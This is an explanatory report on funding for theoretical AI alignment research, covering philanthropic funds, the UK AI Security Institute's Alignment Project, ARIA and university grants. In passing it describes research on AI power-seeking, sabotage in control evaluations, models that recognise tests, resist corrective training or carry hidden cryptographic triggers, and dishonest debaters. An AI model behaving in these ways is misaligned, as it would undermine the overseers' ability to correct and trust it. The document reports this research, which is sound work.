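
One of the fund's grants to the theorist Alexander Turner was $30,000 in 2020 to study when AI systems would seek power. Suppose an agent can either shut down, which leads to one outcome, or carry on, which lets it choose among three others. If each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be the one it wants most, it will carry on three times out of four. Turner proved much more general versions of this for agents that pursue their goals perfectly. The result may not apply to trained systems, because training does not pick goals at random.

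Oliver Habryka, the fund manager who assessed Turner's later grants, had not found this line of research promising. He also regretted its formal presentation, which had led readers to overestimate what the theorems showed. But Turner kept producing more insight than Habryka expected, and Habryka thought someone who could prove a sceptical funder partly wrong was especially worth funding.

By 2023 Turner had moved on to experiments, including a method of steering language models by altering their internal activity. The fund gave Turner's team of five $115,411 for that work and approved another $220,000 for a year of Turner's research, but had not yet paid it. So Turner's funding grew just as the fund became more selective, but the work was no longer mainly theory. The change of direction seems to have been Turner's own choice.

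The collapse also made Habryka reconsider how much the fund should pay researchers. It had aimed to pay about 30 percent below industry salaries, to keep talented people without attracting those who wanted easy money. Habryka now thought it might be better to pay much less and lose some researchers, so that the field could survive the next shock. That would have been a serious cut for theorists who could earn several times as much at an AI company.

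In 2024 Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, stopped funding several smaller areas that Open Philanthropy had supported. Technical AI safety was not among them, so any effect on theorists would have been indirect. One organisation that lost support was Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong and handles grants for Wentworth and Lorell. Tallinn's support for Lightcone grew, with the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommending $513,500 in 2024 and $1,311,000 in 2025.

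### Vanessa Kosoy's funders

Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda starts from a weakness in the standard Bayesian account of learning. A Bayesian agent divides its belief among hypotheses that each give a probability for everything the agent might observe. Because the world is more complicated than any hypothesis the agent can compute, all of its hypotheses may be wrong.

Suppose the agent sees a long string of bits in which every second bit is 0 and the others come from a process too complex for it to model. A person would soon learn to bet on 0 at every second place, but the Bayesian agent isn't guaranteed to, because none of its hypotheses fits the whole string. Kosoy's alternative, infra-Bayesianism, allows hypotheses that describe only part of the world, such as "every second bit is 0". The agent then chooses the policy with the best guaranteed result, whatever the other bits are.

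The Long-Term Future Fund supported this work in late 2020 and again with $100,000 in the period that Bergal and colleagues cover. The second grant paid half of Kosoy's stipend for two years and MIRI paid the other half, so the stipend was about $100,000 a year.

Habryka also assessed this grant, and admitted to having engaged little with the central theory. It was dense, and Habryka had found nobody who could explain it simply. Habryka based the decision mainly on references and on Kosoy's contributions to other discussions, which suggested a deep understanding of the alignment problem. Habryka guessed that the research would help mostly by exposing mistaken assumptions about how machine intelligence works, but was not very confident in that guess.

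This is weak evidence about the theory, though it may have been a reasonable way to spend $100,000. No small fund could study each applicant's work as closely as Open Philanthropy had studied MIRI's. Outside criticism was also scarce. For both Kosoy's agenda and ARC's, the 2025 review lists only one critic, David Matolcsi.

By 2025 the review listed four funders for the agenda: the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Coefficient Giving, ARIA and the AI Security Institute. Neither of Kosoy's earlier funders was on the list. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $140,000 that year for Kosoy's group, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL). At Kosoy's earlier rate of pay, this would support about one and a half of the agenda's three researchers for a year, so the other funders probably cover a substantial part of the cost. Kosoy now has more funders than before, and two of the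 four are public bodies. MIRI's retreat from research could have ended the programme if MIRI had been paying for all of it.

### What Open Philanthropy asked for

Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, claimed in *Why I funded PIBBSS* (2024) that the large funders of AI safety were moving away from agent foundations and interpretability, the study of how models work internally. Kidd thought they now preferred applied research, or basic research useful for governance, such as testing models for dangerous abilities. He gave no figures.

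Open Philanthropy's plans for 2025 support half of this claim. *TAIS RFP*, the guide to its request for proposals in technical AI safety that year, lists 21 research areas and marks seven as favourites. It marks three others as having a high bar for applicants, and advises anyone considering more than one area to avoid those three.

Only one of the 21 areas, the study of inductive biases, is plainly theoretical. Inductive biases are the tendencies that lead a network to learn one pattern when several would fit its training data equally well. This area is neither a favourite nor subject to the high bar. Two others, "conceptual clarity about risks from powerful AI" and "new moonshots for aligning superintelligence", leave room for theory but face the high bar. A fourth, estimating rare misbehaviour from a model's internals, is close to a problem ARC works on.

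All seven favourites involve existing models. One is control evaluations, in which one team uses a model to attempt sabotage while another tries to get useful work out of the model and detect the sabotage. A funder can see which team won when the experiment ends.

Kidd's claim about interpretability is less well supported, because at least six of the 21 areas concern the internals of models, and one of those is a favourite.

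Open Philanthropy may also fund different work from what it says it prefers in a request for proposals. The end of its general grants to MIRI and ARC doesn't clearly show that it had turned against theory, since MIRI itself gave up most of its theoretical work and ARC may not have asked for more money. Coefficient Giving is one of Kosoy's funders, which suggests that it still pays for some theory.

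### How Tallinn's money reaches unusual projects

The Survival and Flourishing Fund allocates money using recommenders' estimates of each project's value rather than a vote on each grant. For its 2024 and 2025 rounds, it recruited twelve recommenders, who judged the applications separately and then discussed them. Each recommender estimated how valuable the first dollar to a project would be and how quickly the value of further dollars would fall as the grant grew. Tallinn made similar estimates about each recommender to decide how much money to distribute on that person's advice. Software then simulated many ways of dividing the money, the recommenders revised their estimates as they talked, and Tallinn could adjust the final amounts.

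A simplified example shows why this helps unusual projects. Suppose three recommenders have $100,000 each. One thinks a strange theory project is worth 10 points a dollar for its first $80,000, and the other two think it is worth nothing. All three think a popular project is worth 6 points a dollar, however large the grant. If the fund averaged their scores, the strange project would get 3.3 points a dollar, and all the money would go to the popular one. When each recommender directs a separate share, the enthusiast can give the strange project $80,000, and the remaining $220,000 goes to the popular one. Open Philanthropy happened to find such an enthusiast for MIRI in 2017, while the Survival and Flourishing Fund's process is designed to let enthusiasts direct money to projects that others rate poorly.

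The fund has six recommenders in its Main Track and three each in its Fairness and Freedom Tracks, which focus on AI's effects on those two values. Every recommender may assess any eligible application. The fund also distributes some money based on its calculation of what a hypothetical recommender with the group's average opinions would do.

The table gives its recommendations for groups whose work is largely theoretical. A dash means the group is not on the published list, which is not quite complete.

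| Group | 2024 | 2025 | Part of the 2025 sum that requires matching gifts | Freedom Track's share of the 2025 sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIBBSS (fellowships for researchers from other fields) | – | $1,014,000 | $994,000 | 99% |
| ACS Research (systems of many interacting agents) | $64,000 | $706,000 | $306,000 | 98% |
| Sam Eisenstat | $103,000 | $593,000 | none | 33% |
| John Wentworth | – | $258,000 | none | 47% |
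| AFFINE | – | $244,000 | none | 66% |
| David Lorell | – | $230,000 | none | 48% |
| Topos Institute (category theory) | $213,000 | $220,000 | $20,000 | 96% |
| James Payor | – | $202,000 | none | 17% |
| CORAL | – | $140,000 | none | 51% |
| Live Theory | – | $128,000 | $70,000 | 46% |
| ARC | $197,000 | – | – | – |
| **Total** | **$577,000** | **$3,735,000** | **$1,390,000** | **71%** |

Part of the increase comes from a new option that let applicants in 2025 take some or all of their money as a matching pledge, which Tallinn pays only if other donors give too. The fund's software rated such applications more highly because each pledge could bring in outside money. Even excluding pledges, these groups' share of the money the fund recommended rose from 3 percent in 2024 to 9.5 percent in 2025.

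Which groups count as theory is a matter of judgement, and PIBBSS and ACS Research both do other kinds of work. Without those two, theory's share still rose from 2.7 to 7.8 percent. Kidd's claim therefore fits Open Philanthropy's stated preferences much better than it fits Tallinn's giving, which shifted toward theory soon after Kidd made the claim. Theory was still a small part of the round. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) counts 89 organisations in the round and classifies 86 percent of the money as going to AI.

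The Freedom Track's three recommenders accounted for 71 percent of the theory money in 2025, compared with 41 percent of the whole round. Two of them are publicly known, Nell Watson and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz. Before the round, the fund expected this track to recommend $2 million to $4 million, but the final figure was $14 million. Much of theory's good year therefore came from Tallinn's willingness to give far more than planned on three people's advice.

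The imaginary average recommender gave nothing to PIBBSS, ACS Research or Live Theory. But it had only about a tenth of the money and might have funded them if it had more, so a conventional committee would not necessarily have rejected them. It did support Eisenstat, Wentworth, Lorell, Payor, AFFINE and CORAL, so support for agent foundations wasn't limited to one enthusiast.

The disadvantage is that a group's income can depend on who advises Tallinn that year. ACS Research's funding rose from $64,000 to $706,000 in one year, and could presumably fall just as fast. Eisenstat's entire 2024 grant came from the Freedom Track. The Main Track also contributed the next year, when its members included Soares and Bourgon of MIRI, who knew Eisenstat's work well but were also former colleagues.

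Two other features of the process matter to small groups. Applicants can receive an advance, called a speculation grant, long before the recommenders finish. Payor had already been awarded $210,000 when the recommenders settled on $202,000, and Wentworth had been awarded $200,000 of an eventual $258,000. For a researcher with no employer, the timing may matter as much as the amount. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) also lists what the recommenders would support with more money, which other donors can use without assessing the research themselves.

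For 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to distribute between $20 million and $40 million. It expected half of that to go through the Main Track, again with six recommenders, according to its *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*.

### PIBBSS and the pull of experiments

PIBBSS, now called Principles of Intelligence, brings academics from fields such as physics, biology and law into AI safety, mainly through a summer fellowship. In 2024 Kidd gave it $25,000, the minimum its appeal on the donation site Manifund needed to go ahead. He saw PIBBSS as a place for basic research that would probably fail but might be critical if standard methods did not work. He said he did not really know how to evaluate such research and preferred to rely on experts, including those at PIBBSS.

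Kidd mainly worried that PIBBSS was drifting towards mainstream interpretability. He thought this drift might make PIBBSS easier to fund but would be a mistake, since few other places would take in strange ideas.

Nora Ammann, who had led PIBBSS until that June, replied that the group's thinking had begun to change in summer 2023, and gave a reason unrelated to funders. Ammann had not been entirely happy with the research from the first two years. Many theoretical projects had seemed compelling but came to nothing, because the researchers could not tell whether they were making progress. Ammann still wanted PIBBSS to put theory first, with experimental machine learning making up 10 to 15 percent of its fellows' projects, and thought PIBBSS would start to lose its character if that share rose above 20 percent.

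Lucas Teixeira, PIBBSS's research director, preferred quick tests on current models to the traditional route in agent foundations, which runs from philosophy through mathematics to engineering. But he did not want his own taste to decide everything PIBBSS supported, and he thought MIRI's recent change of direction had strengthened the case for hosting other kinds of research.

Another reader, Adam Scholl, asked whether Darwin, Carnot or Shannon would have described their work as depending on immediate feedback from existing systems. Teixeira replied that he would be surprised if Carnot and Shannon had not benefited from the industrial advances of their day. These examples don't settle the argument, because Carnot could study real steam engines, while nobody can yet study the superintelligent systems that alignment theorists worry about. Teixeira calls today's models "proxies" for those systems,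 so how useful experiments are to a theorist depends on how good the proxies are.

One PIBBSS project shows what theorists can gain from experiments. Adam Shai applied computational mechanics, a theory from physics, to language models. The theory describes what a system must keep track of to predict a sequence well. Shai and colleagues used it to predict a geometric pattern inside a trained network, and then found that pattern. Shai now works with Simplex, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $74,000 for the group in 2024. According to the 2025 review, Simplex's area has 10 to 50 full-time staff, and its funders include Coefficient Giving and the Astera Institute. One case can't show that the experiments brought in the money, but it fits Kidd's view of what large funders prefer.

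In 2025 PIBBSS received the largest recommendation of any group in the table, $1,014,000, nearly all of it from the Freedom Track. All but $20,000 was a matching pledge. The fund matches outside donations at different rates, such as $0.50, $1 or $3 for each dollar raised. At the $1 rate, PIBBSS would have to raise $994,000 from other donors to collect the full amount.

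## Does any government pay for such research?

The British government funds theoretical alignment research, together with companies and philanthropists. In July 2025 its AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, a grant fund with just over £15 million. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, about a fifth of it from OpenAI, and the institute had chosen 60 projects. The institute invited theorists to apply, and ARC received a grant. But the institute has since all but ruled out the second round it promised for summer 2026, and three of its staff, including its chief scientist, have left to start a nonprofit. Canada, the United States and another British agency have also paid for some related theory.

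### What the fund asked for

The AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is part of the UK government's science department and is best known for testing new AI models for dangerous abilities. Its staff wrote a research agenda for the Alignment Project, arranged by academic discipline. In UK AISI's *Our priority research areas*, they listed the fields roughly from most theoretical to most empirical and advised readers to skip to their own. The theoretical fields include information theory, computational complexity theory, game theory and learning theory. The staff deliberately chose areas that they thought AI safety researchers underrate, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Research Agenda*.

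This arrangement addressed two of the reasons alignment theory has depended on philanthropists: few people can referee it, and established disciplines don't see its questions as theirs. A complexity theorist who has never read anything by MIRI or ARC can still recognise a problem about what a limited computer can verify, and so can the colleagues who review the proposal.

Many of the agenda's questions concern scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems whose work people can't check directly. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed one approach, called debate, in 2018. Two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a judge who has much less time and ability than they do.

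Suppose an AI system adds up 1,048,576 invoices and reports a false total. A second system disputes it, so the judge asks the first for the total of each half of the pile. If those two figures add up to the false total, at least one of them must be false, and the second system points out which. The judge then has the first system split that half in the same way. After 20 rounds, the judge has done 20 additions instead of about a million, and only one invoice is left to read.

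Irving and colleagues proved that a judge who can make only quick checks could settle any problem in the class PSPACE by judging a debate between perfect debaters. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long the computer takes.

Real debaters have limited abilities, so an honest one can lose. In the invoice example, the honest system can add, so it knows which half has the wrong total. Now suppose the argument is about whether a number hundreds of digits long is prime. Quick tests can show that the number has factors without finding any of them. The dishonest system claims that there is no factor up to the number's square root. When challenged, it says there is none in the lower half of that range and none in the upper half. The honest system knows that one of these claims is false but can't tell which. If it guesses wrong, it loses,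 and it would have to guess right hundreds of times in a row.

Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. Complexity theorists ask which rules of debate would let an honest system win without doing far more computation than a dishonest one. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed such rules in 2025. Their proof assumes that small errors in judging individual steps don't change the conclusion much, and nobody knows how many real arguments meet that condition.

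Even a perfect set of rules for debate would not be enough, because training might never produce the honest strategy. Sequent, the nonprofit that Irving and colleagues founded in 2026, says debate is useless if its safe outcomes exist in theory but training can't reach them in practice. Predicting which outcomes training will reach is a problem for learning theorists and game theorists.

Two of the fund's seven expert advisers, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and the computer scientist Andrea Lincoln, particularly welcomed its interest in provable guarantees. Lincoln's reason, which UK AISI quotes on the fund's website, is that a solution must be "robust to optimization pressure". A system trained to score well may find the weakness its developers missed, so good average results are less reassuring than they would be for a bridge, where nothing is searching for the load its engineers forgot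 to test.

The fund's staff told applicants that they had no preference between theoretical and empirical studies, or between immediate and long-term benefits. They also accepted projects on restraining AI systems that misbehave, so only part of the £27 million went to alignment in the narrower sense. The fund was still more open to theorists than Open Philanthropy's request for proposals the same year, in which only one of 21 areas was plainly theoretical.

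### Choosing 60 projects from 800

The first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about one in 13 applications, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The winners came from eight countries.

Applicants began with a short proposal. The institute's researchers judged it on relevance, feasibility, innovation, "actionability" and the team's ability, and a successful proposal had to pass on all five. Each shortlisted applicant then spent three or four weeks improving the plan and budget with one of the institute's researchers, known as a research sponsor. A separate panel of experts and a selection board made the final assessment. The sponsors took no part in it, which UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) says was to avoid "advocacy bias".

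First-stage applications closed on 10 September 2025, and the institute planned to reply by 18 September, eight days later. At half an hour each, 800 proposals would take 400 hours to read, or a full week's work for ten people. By comparison, Daniel Dewey spent about 100 hours on MIRI's agenda alone when Open Philanthropy was considering its first grant. Theorists with an unfamiliar idea had to make it quick to understand, though those who reached the shortlist got much more attention.

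In late November Irving (2025), then the institute's chief scientist, appealed on social media for more funders, saying his team had found about 100 very promising applications but was £13 million to £17 million short. With the original £15 million, that suggests the whole list would have cost £28 million to £32 million, or about £300,000 a project. By February the fund had raised another £12 million, almost the £13 million he had said it needed at minimum, which brought the total to £27 million. But it supported only 60 projects, at an average of £450,000. Either the chosen projects were more expensive than the rest of the list or the £27 million includes other support, such as computing.

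The fund's grant to LawZero, a nonprofit, raises a question about conflicts of interest because LawZero's founder, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is one of the fund's seven expert advisers. The advisers guide the fund's direction, but a separate selection board makes the decisions, and the institute said it would take conflicts into account from the first stage. Still, the overlap is similar to Christiano's advising Open Philanthropy on MIRI after working with MIRI's researchers. Government funders, like philanthropic ones, face a shortage of experts with no stake in the outcome.

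The grant conditions suited universities better than independent researchers. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and most were meant to last six months to two years. The institute normally paid monthly in arrears, after the recipient had reported on agreed milestones. The lead applicant needed an employment contract with the organisation receiving the money, so most PhD students could not lead a project. The grant agreement would end if the lead researcher changed university.

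A salaried professor could easily accept these terms, but Abram Demski could not have applied in the months after he left MIRI without finding an organisation to employ him. A small nonprofit would also have needed enough cash to pay its staff until the first payment arrived. But the Survival and Flourishing Fund can advance money before its recommenders finish their recommendations.

The institute recommended that projects it paid for directly last only four to six months, which is short for theoretical work, though it seems to have been flexible. The ELLIS Institute (2026), a research centre in Tübingen, received two years of funding from the UK's science department to study whether models can detect when they are being tested.

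### What the awards pay for

Funders, universities and recipients have described eleven of the grants in some detail. The table groups them by the kind of work they seem to involve, based on these short descriptions.

| Recipients | Subject | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| ARC | Estimating a network's behaviour from its internal computation | Mainly theory |
| Dirk Bergemann (Yale), Stephen Morris (MIT) and colleagues | Rules and information that shape an AI system's behaviour | Mainly theory |
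| Ben Van Roy (Stanford) | How training can produce a dangerously misaligned system | Mainly theory |
| John Duchi, Ben Van Roy and Ramesh Johari (Stanford) | What data an AI system needs to reflect honest human preferences | Mainly theory |
| Zhijing Jin (Toronto) | Guarantees for groups of AI systems that work together | Mainly theory |
| Linglong Kong (Alberta) | Whether corrective training after release can be trusted | Mainly theory |
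| Bei Jiang (Alberta) | Measuring very rare failures | Mixed |
| Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli (Stanford) | Making the results of training more predictable | Mixed |
| Yonatan Kahn (Toronto) | Testing theories of learning on simulated physics data | Mixed |
| LawZero | An AI system designed to explain and not to act | Mainly building and testing |
| ELLIS Institute | Whether models recognise tests | Mainly experiments |

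Six of the eleven are mainly theoretical. That proportion probably doesn't hold for all 60, since the institute and the universities chose which grants to publicise. The fund also shared the cost of another empirical study, *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), with Coefficient Giving.

Bergemann and Morris's project applies mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how to choose rules that lead self-interested people to produce a desired result. A standard example is a sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Someone who values a painting at £100 can't do better than to bid £100. A lower bid wouldn't reduce the price they pay if they win, but it could lose them the painting. A higher bid would change the result only by winning them the painting for more than £100. The seller therefore gets honest bids without having to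 trust the bidders.

Someone overseeing an AI system would like similar rules that make honesty the system's best strategy, whatever its goals. But the auction works because the seller knows roughly what bidders want, which is to get the painting cheaply, and because bidders can't change the rules. The overseer of a very capable AI system may not know even roughly what it wants, and the system may be able to change the rules.

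The project also studies "memory design", which has no close equivalent in human institutions. For example, an overseer could ask an AI system a question, erase its memory of the conversation and ask again. A system that had invented its first answer might give a different one the second time. The test would fail if the system reliably invented the same lie, and theory might help show when that would happen. Another part of the project models how an AI system adapts to its users' preferences over time, and what is lost when it does.

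Silverstein and Ganguli's project concerns optimisers, the procedures that adjust a network during training. An ordinary optimiser is a little like a ball rolling with friction over hills, where lower ground means smaller errors. The ball stops in a valley that is hard to predict. Silverstein and G. Bruno De Luca developed a method that works more like a ball without friction. Because the ball loses no energy, it keeps moving, and the time it spends in each region follows a known probability distribution.

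This could matter for alignment if a network can learn two solutions that do equally well in training, one aligned and the other not. Developers who knew the odds of each might find a way to change them. The Stanford researchers plan to test the method on larger models and see whether it can steer training towards aligned solutions when misaligned ones are simpler.

Of the eleven projects, Van Roy's is the closest to MIRI's old concerns. According to Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*, it aims to develop a general mathematical model of how a training process can produce a system that poses a catastrophic risk. None of the eleven directly continues agent foundations, and none of the researchers named in the table is known for work at MIRI. Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda has received funding from the AI Security Institute, but the 2025 review that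 lists this funding doesn't specify whether it came from the Alignment Project.

ARC's is the only one of these grants for heuristic arguments, but Jiang is working on a problem that ARC also studies: estimating how often a model will fail in ways too rare to appear in ordinary tests. Jiang plans to use existing statistical tools for rare events, which few people apply to language models. This approach should give usable estimates sooner than ARC's, though ARC's, if it succeeds, would also explain why the failures happen.

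Most of the people in the table are professors of subjects such as economics, statistics and physics, and their salaries don't depend on alignment research. The fund therefore seems to have done more to bring established academics into alignment theory than to replace the donors who support existing theory groups.

### Whose money is it?

The fund has 16 named backers, and the table sorts them by type.

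| Type | Backers | Known contributions |
|---|---|---|
| Public or largely public bodies | AI Security Institute, UK Research and Innovation, ARIA, Canadian AI Safety Institute, CIFAR, Australia's AI Safety Institute | CIFAR: 1 million Canadian dollars (about £0.5 million) |
| Companies | OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic | OpenAI: £5.6 million; Amazon and Anthropic: computing |
| Philanthropies and investment funds | Schmidt Sciences, Renaissance Philanthropy, Halcyon Futures, AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Safe AI Fund, Sympatico Ventures | not itemised |

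Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reports that Amazon and Anthropic contributed computing. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* gives the total and OpenAI's share, but does not divide the rest between public and private money. Public bodies supplied at most £21.4 million, or 79 percent of the total, and probably much less, because nine other private backers also contributed.

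The British government's most distinctive contribution may have been its staff, who wrote the agenda, found the applicants, reviewed 800 proposals and ran the grants. Private donors could then pay for projects that specialists had already examined, without assembling a panel like the one Open Philanthropy used for MIRI in 2016. But the specialists came from the same small community. Irving and his colleague Jacob Pfau are two of the main researchers on asymptotic guarantees.

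In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI announced a grant of $7.5 million (about £5.6 million) to the fund, citing the institute's existing process and large pool of reviewed proposals among its reasons. OpenAI also said that its money would not influence the selection. This is plausible for the first round, since Irving's team had reviewed the applications before OpenAI joined. But OpenAI provides a fifth of the fund's money, so it could have some influence over later rounds, if only because the organisers would want it to give again.

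OpenAI says it supports outside research because AI companies, though best placed to do work that needs their newest models and a great deal of computing power, have no advantage in many other kinds of inquiry. It wants independent groups to explore "conceptual, theoretical, and blue-sky ideas" that may not fit any one organisation's plans. It also accepts that today's main methods may not work on more advanced systems, in which case the field would need research that doesn't share those methods' assumptions.

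This is close to Richard Nelson's explanation of why companies underfund basic research, except that here a company makes the argument about itself. The grant shows that an AI company will sometimes donate to theory, but OpenAI isn't buying anything with it, and competitors can use whatever the recipients publish.

Irving came to a similar view after leaving Google DeepMind for the government. In *Reflections on AISI*, he recalls that when he left, he thought most technical safety work belonged inside AI companies. He now calls this "a bad take". He thinks companies' safety teams have settled on a fairly narrow range of strategies, partly because they concentrate on what only they can do and partly because of groupthink.

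### The second round

In February 2026 the government and the AI Security Institute said that applications for a second round would open that summer, and the fund's website still gave that date in March. By August the institute had replaced the date with a notice that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expected to run other academic grant programmes.

The notice gives no reason. The institute's alignment team had been losing people, which may partly explain this. Irving left to move back to California for family reasons and stayed on as an adviser. In June he announced Sequent with Pfau and Alex Holness-Tofts, also from the alignment team, and four people from Timaeus, a nonprofit that applies a branch of mathematics called singular learning theory to alignment. More of the institute's alignment researchers planned to join them.

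The institute's other grants are not close substitutes for the Alignment Project. UK AISI's *Grants* describes a Challenge Fund for questions about AI security and safety, such as cyber-attacks and misuse. It offers up to £200,000 a project, a fifth of the Alignment Project's usual maximum. The institute also chose 20 projects for a scheme on AI's effects on infrastructure and society, which has closed to applications.

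Existing grants can continue, since many were meant to last a year or two. But a theorist who started a two-year project in early 2026 will need new money in 2028, and so far the government fund has no second round to apply to. Open Philanthropy, by contrast, renewed its general support for MIRI several times despite its doubts about the research.

Sequent intends to raise $100 million to $150 million, roughly three to four times the value of the Alignment Project, and to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. Its areas of interest include debate, learning theory, heuristic arguments and agent foundations. The founders expect that one large organisation can raise this much money more easily than a collection of small ones. They recognise that this could put smaller groups at a disadvantage, and say they will recommend those groups to funders and may pass some grant money on to them. If they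 succeed, the people who ran the government's fund will compete for private money with some of the groups they used to assess.

They considered joining an AI company, but decided that they needed to be free to speak out if their research showed that alignment was harder than companies assumed. They also thought that researchers who joined a company to pursue a different approach would find it hard to avoid being drawn into more urgent safety work. They worry that the same could happen at Sequent, so they plan to divide their effort among several approaches from the start.

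### Canada

Canada's part in the Alignment Project is small but theoretical. CIFAR, a research charity funded by the Canadian, Alberta and Québec governments and by private donors, committed 1 million Canadian dollars. CIFAR chose four projects, those of Jin, Kong, Jiang and Kahn, which Brooks (2026) describes in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*. Each receives $165,000 for one year, along with computing and expert help, and may get a second year.

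Funding all four for one year costs $660,000. Renewing them all at the same rate would bring the total to $1.32 million, so CIFAR would have to increase its commitment or renew only two.

Kong's project is an example of a mainstream statistician working on an alignment problem. Developers often respond to bad behaviour in a released model by training it further on new examples. If the model has learned to resist or evade correction, a few good results afterwards may be weak evidence that the training worked. Kong wants to establish how much corrective training is enough, and whether it can be a reliable safety mechanism at all. A negative answer would also be useful, because developers would then know to look for more fundamental safeguards.

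Kahn's project addresses a weakness in theories of learning, which often assume much simpler data than real models receive. Nobody knows exactly what process produced real data, so the project uses simulated particle physics. The simulated data is also complicated, but the researchers know the quantities that generated it and can check whether a network has learned them.

### ARIA

ARIA, the British government's agency for high-risk research, launched a separate programme called Safeguarded AI in 2024 with £59 million, more than twice the size of the Alignment Project. All of the money is for one ambitious idea. An AI system would propose a plan or control software, along with a mathematical proof that the plan or software stays within agreed safety limits, and a simpler program would check the proof.

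For example, an AI system might write software to manage a large battery. Engineers would supply a mathematical model of how the battery heats up and set a temperature limit. The system would have to prove that its software keeps the battery within that limit in every situation the model allows. People could rely on a check of the proof without understanding or trusting the AI system. But if the model leaves out a way for the battery to overheat, the battery could still catch fire even though the proof is valid. An adequate model of a whole society is much harder to write than one of a battery.

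ARIA's *Funded projects* lists teams working on category theory and formal verification, and people who study how such tools would fit into society. Category theory is a branch of mathematics that describes how parts combine into larger wholes, and ARIA's researchers need it to join many small models into a large one. Formal verification uses mathematical proof to check that software does what it should. The programme was still accepting funding applications in September 2026, so it has outlasted the Alignment Project's only round.

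This money supports a different group of theorists from those at ARC or formerly at MIRI. ARC wants to understand networks that developers have already trained, while ARIA's approach avoids having to understand them. The groups overlap slightly, since ARIA helps fund Kosoy's agenda.

### The United States

The nearest American equivalent is Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a programme that the National Science Foundation began in 2023 with about $20 million. It paid university researchers to find ways to keep machine-learning systems, such as those that control vehicles or robots, safe in unfamiliar conditions. Some of this work is mathematical, but it is closer to established engineering than to agent foundations or heuristic arguments.

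Open Philanthropy paid part of the programme's cost, so the programme was not an independent source of money either. A professor with one of these federal grants could be relying partly on the same donors as MIRI. The arrangement also gave Open Philanthropy access to the foundation's reviewers and to university scientists who might never have applied to a philanthropist. OpenAI later gained similar access through the British institute.

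Federal money has supported research on ARC's subject more directly through individuals such as Wilson Wu and Michael Winer. But graduate fellowships like Wu's go to promising students in almost any science, so Wu did not have to convince a government panel that heuristic arguments were worth funding.

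## Do universities or AI companies sustain it?

Universities pay the salaries of some professors who work on alignment theory, but much of the money for their students and postdocs comes from philanthropists and, more recently, from the Alignment Project. A university can also end work that still has funding, as Oxford did when it closed the Future of Humanity Institute in 2024. The AI company Google DeepMind has published theoretical work on debate, a method in which two AI systems argue before a weaker judge. University theorists have since corrected and improved that work.

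### A group in Texas

Open Philanthropy recommended $1,650,000 over three years to the University of Texas at Austin for research led by Scott Aaronson on AI safety and computational complexity theory, the study of how much time, memory or communication a problem requires. Aaronson, best known for work on quantum computing, had previously worked at OpenAI. He announced the grant in his blog post *Theoretical Computer Science for AI Alignment … and More*. He planned to hire students and postdocs to study how neural networks work internally, how they behave on inputs unlike their training data, and how someone could use cryptography to hide a trigger in a model. He also wanted the group to be a "consulting shop" for anyone working on alignment who had a problem in theoretical computer science. Some of his students were already working closely with ARC, whose founder, Christiano, had once been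 his student.

Aaronson would presumably still be a professor without Open Philanthropy's grant. But the grant provides about $550,000 a year for the people around him, who would need another source if it ran out. The usual source is the National Science Foundation (NSF). When Aaronson announced the grant, the NSF had just halved the number of graduate fellowships it awarded, and he wasn't sure he could get federal money even for quantum computing.

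Open Philanthropy has funded other professors in the same way. The table draws on Good Ventures' grant list, Open Philanthropy's *Cornell University AI Safety Research* and *University of Illinois AI Alignment Research*, and Longterm Wiki's *Stanford University — AI Alignment Research (Barrett and Viteri)*.

| University | Researchers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Texas at Austin | Scott Aaronson | $1,650,000 over three years |
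| Texas at Austin | Christian Tarsney and Brad Knox | $885,000 over two years |
| Cornell | Lionel Levine | $342,645 |
| Stanford | Clark Barrett and Scott Viteri | $153,820 |
| Illinois | Ben Levinstein | $80,000 |

These five grants total $3.1 million, about a fifth of what Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI between 2016 and 2020. The list is probably incomplete, and some of the money may have paid for experiments. Each grant supports particular researchers, so the university has no obligation to continue the work when the money runs out.

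### How outsiders repaired a proof about debate

The Texas group's clearest result so far started from a mistake made outside the group. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposed rules of debate meant to deal with obfuscated arguments, whose flaws neither side can find. Jonah Brown-Cohen and Georgios Piliouras worked on it at Google DeepMind, and Irving at the AI Security Institute.

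Under the rules, one system breaks its claim into parts, and the other only has to estimate how likely each part is to be true. The first system must then pick an estimate and say whether it is too high or too low. For example, if the honest system can't tell which half of a range contains a number's factor, it can give each half a 50 percent chance. The dishonest system doesn't know where the factor is either, so it can't reliably say which estimate is too low. However, an honest system can lose with a correct argument if the argument depends on very small differences in probability.

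The main theorem in the first version was wrong because it defined that dependence using conditional probabilities, the chances of one part being true given the answers to others, instead of the probability of each part on its own. Three university theorists, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun at Texas and Lijie Chen at Berkeley, found and fixed the error and became co-authors of the version dated July 2026. In 2016, by contrast, Open Philanthropy had struggled to find qualified readers for one of MIRI's papers.

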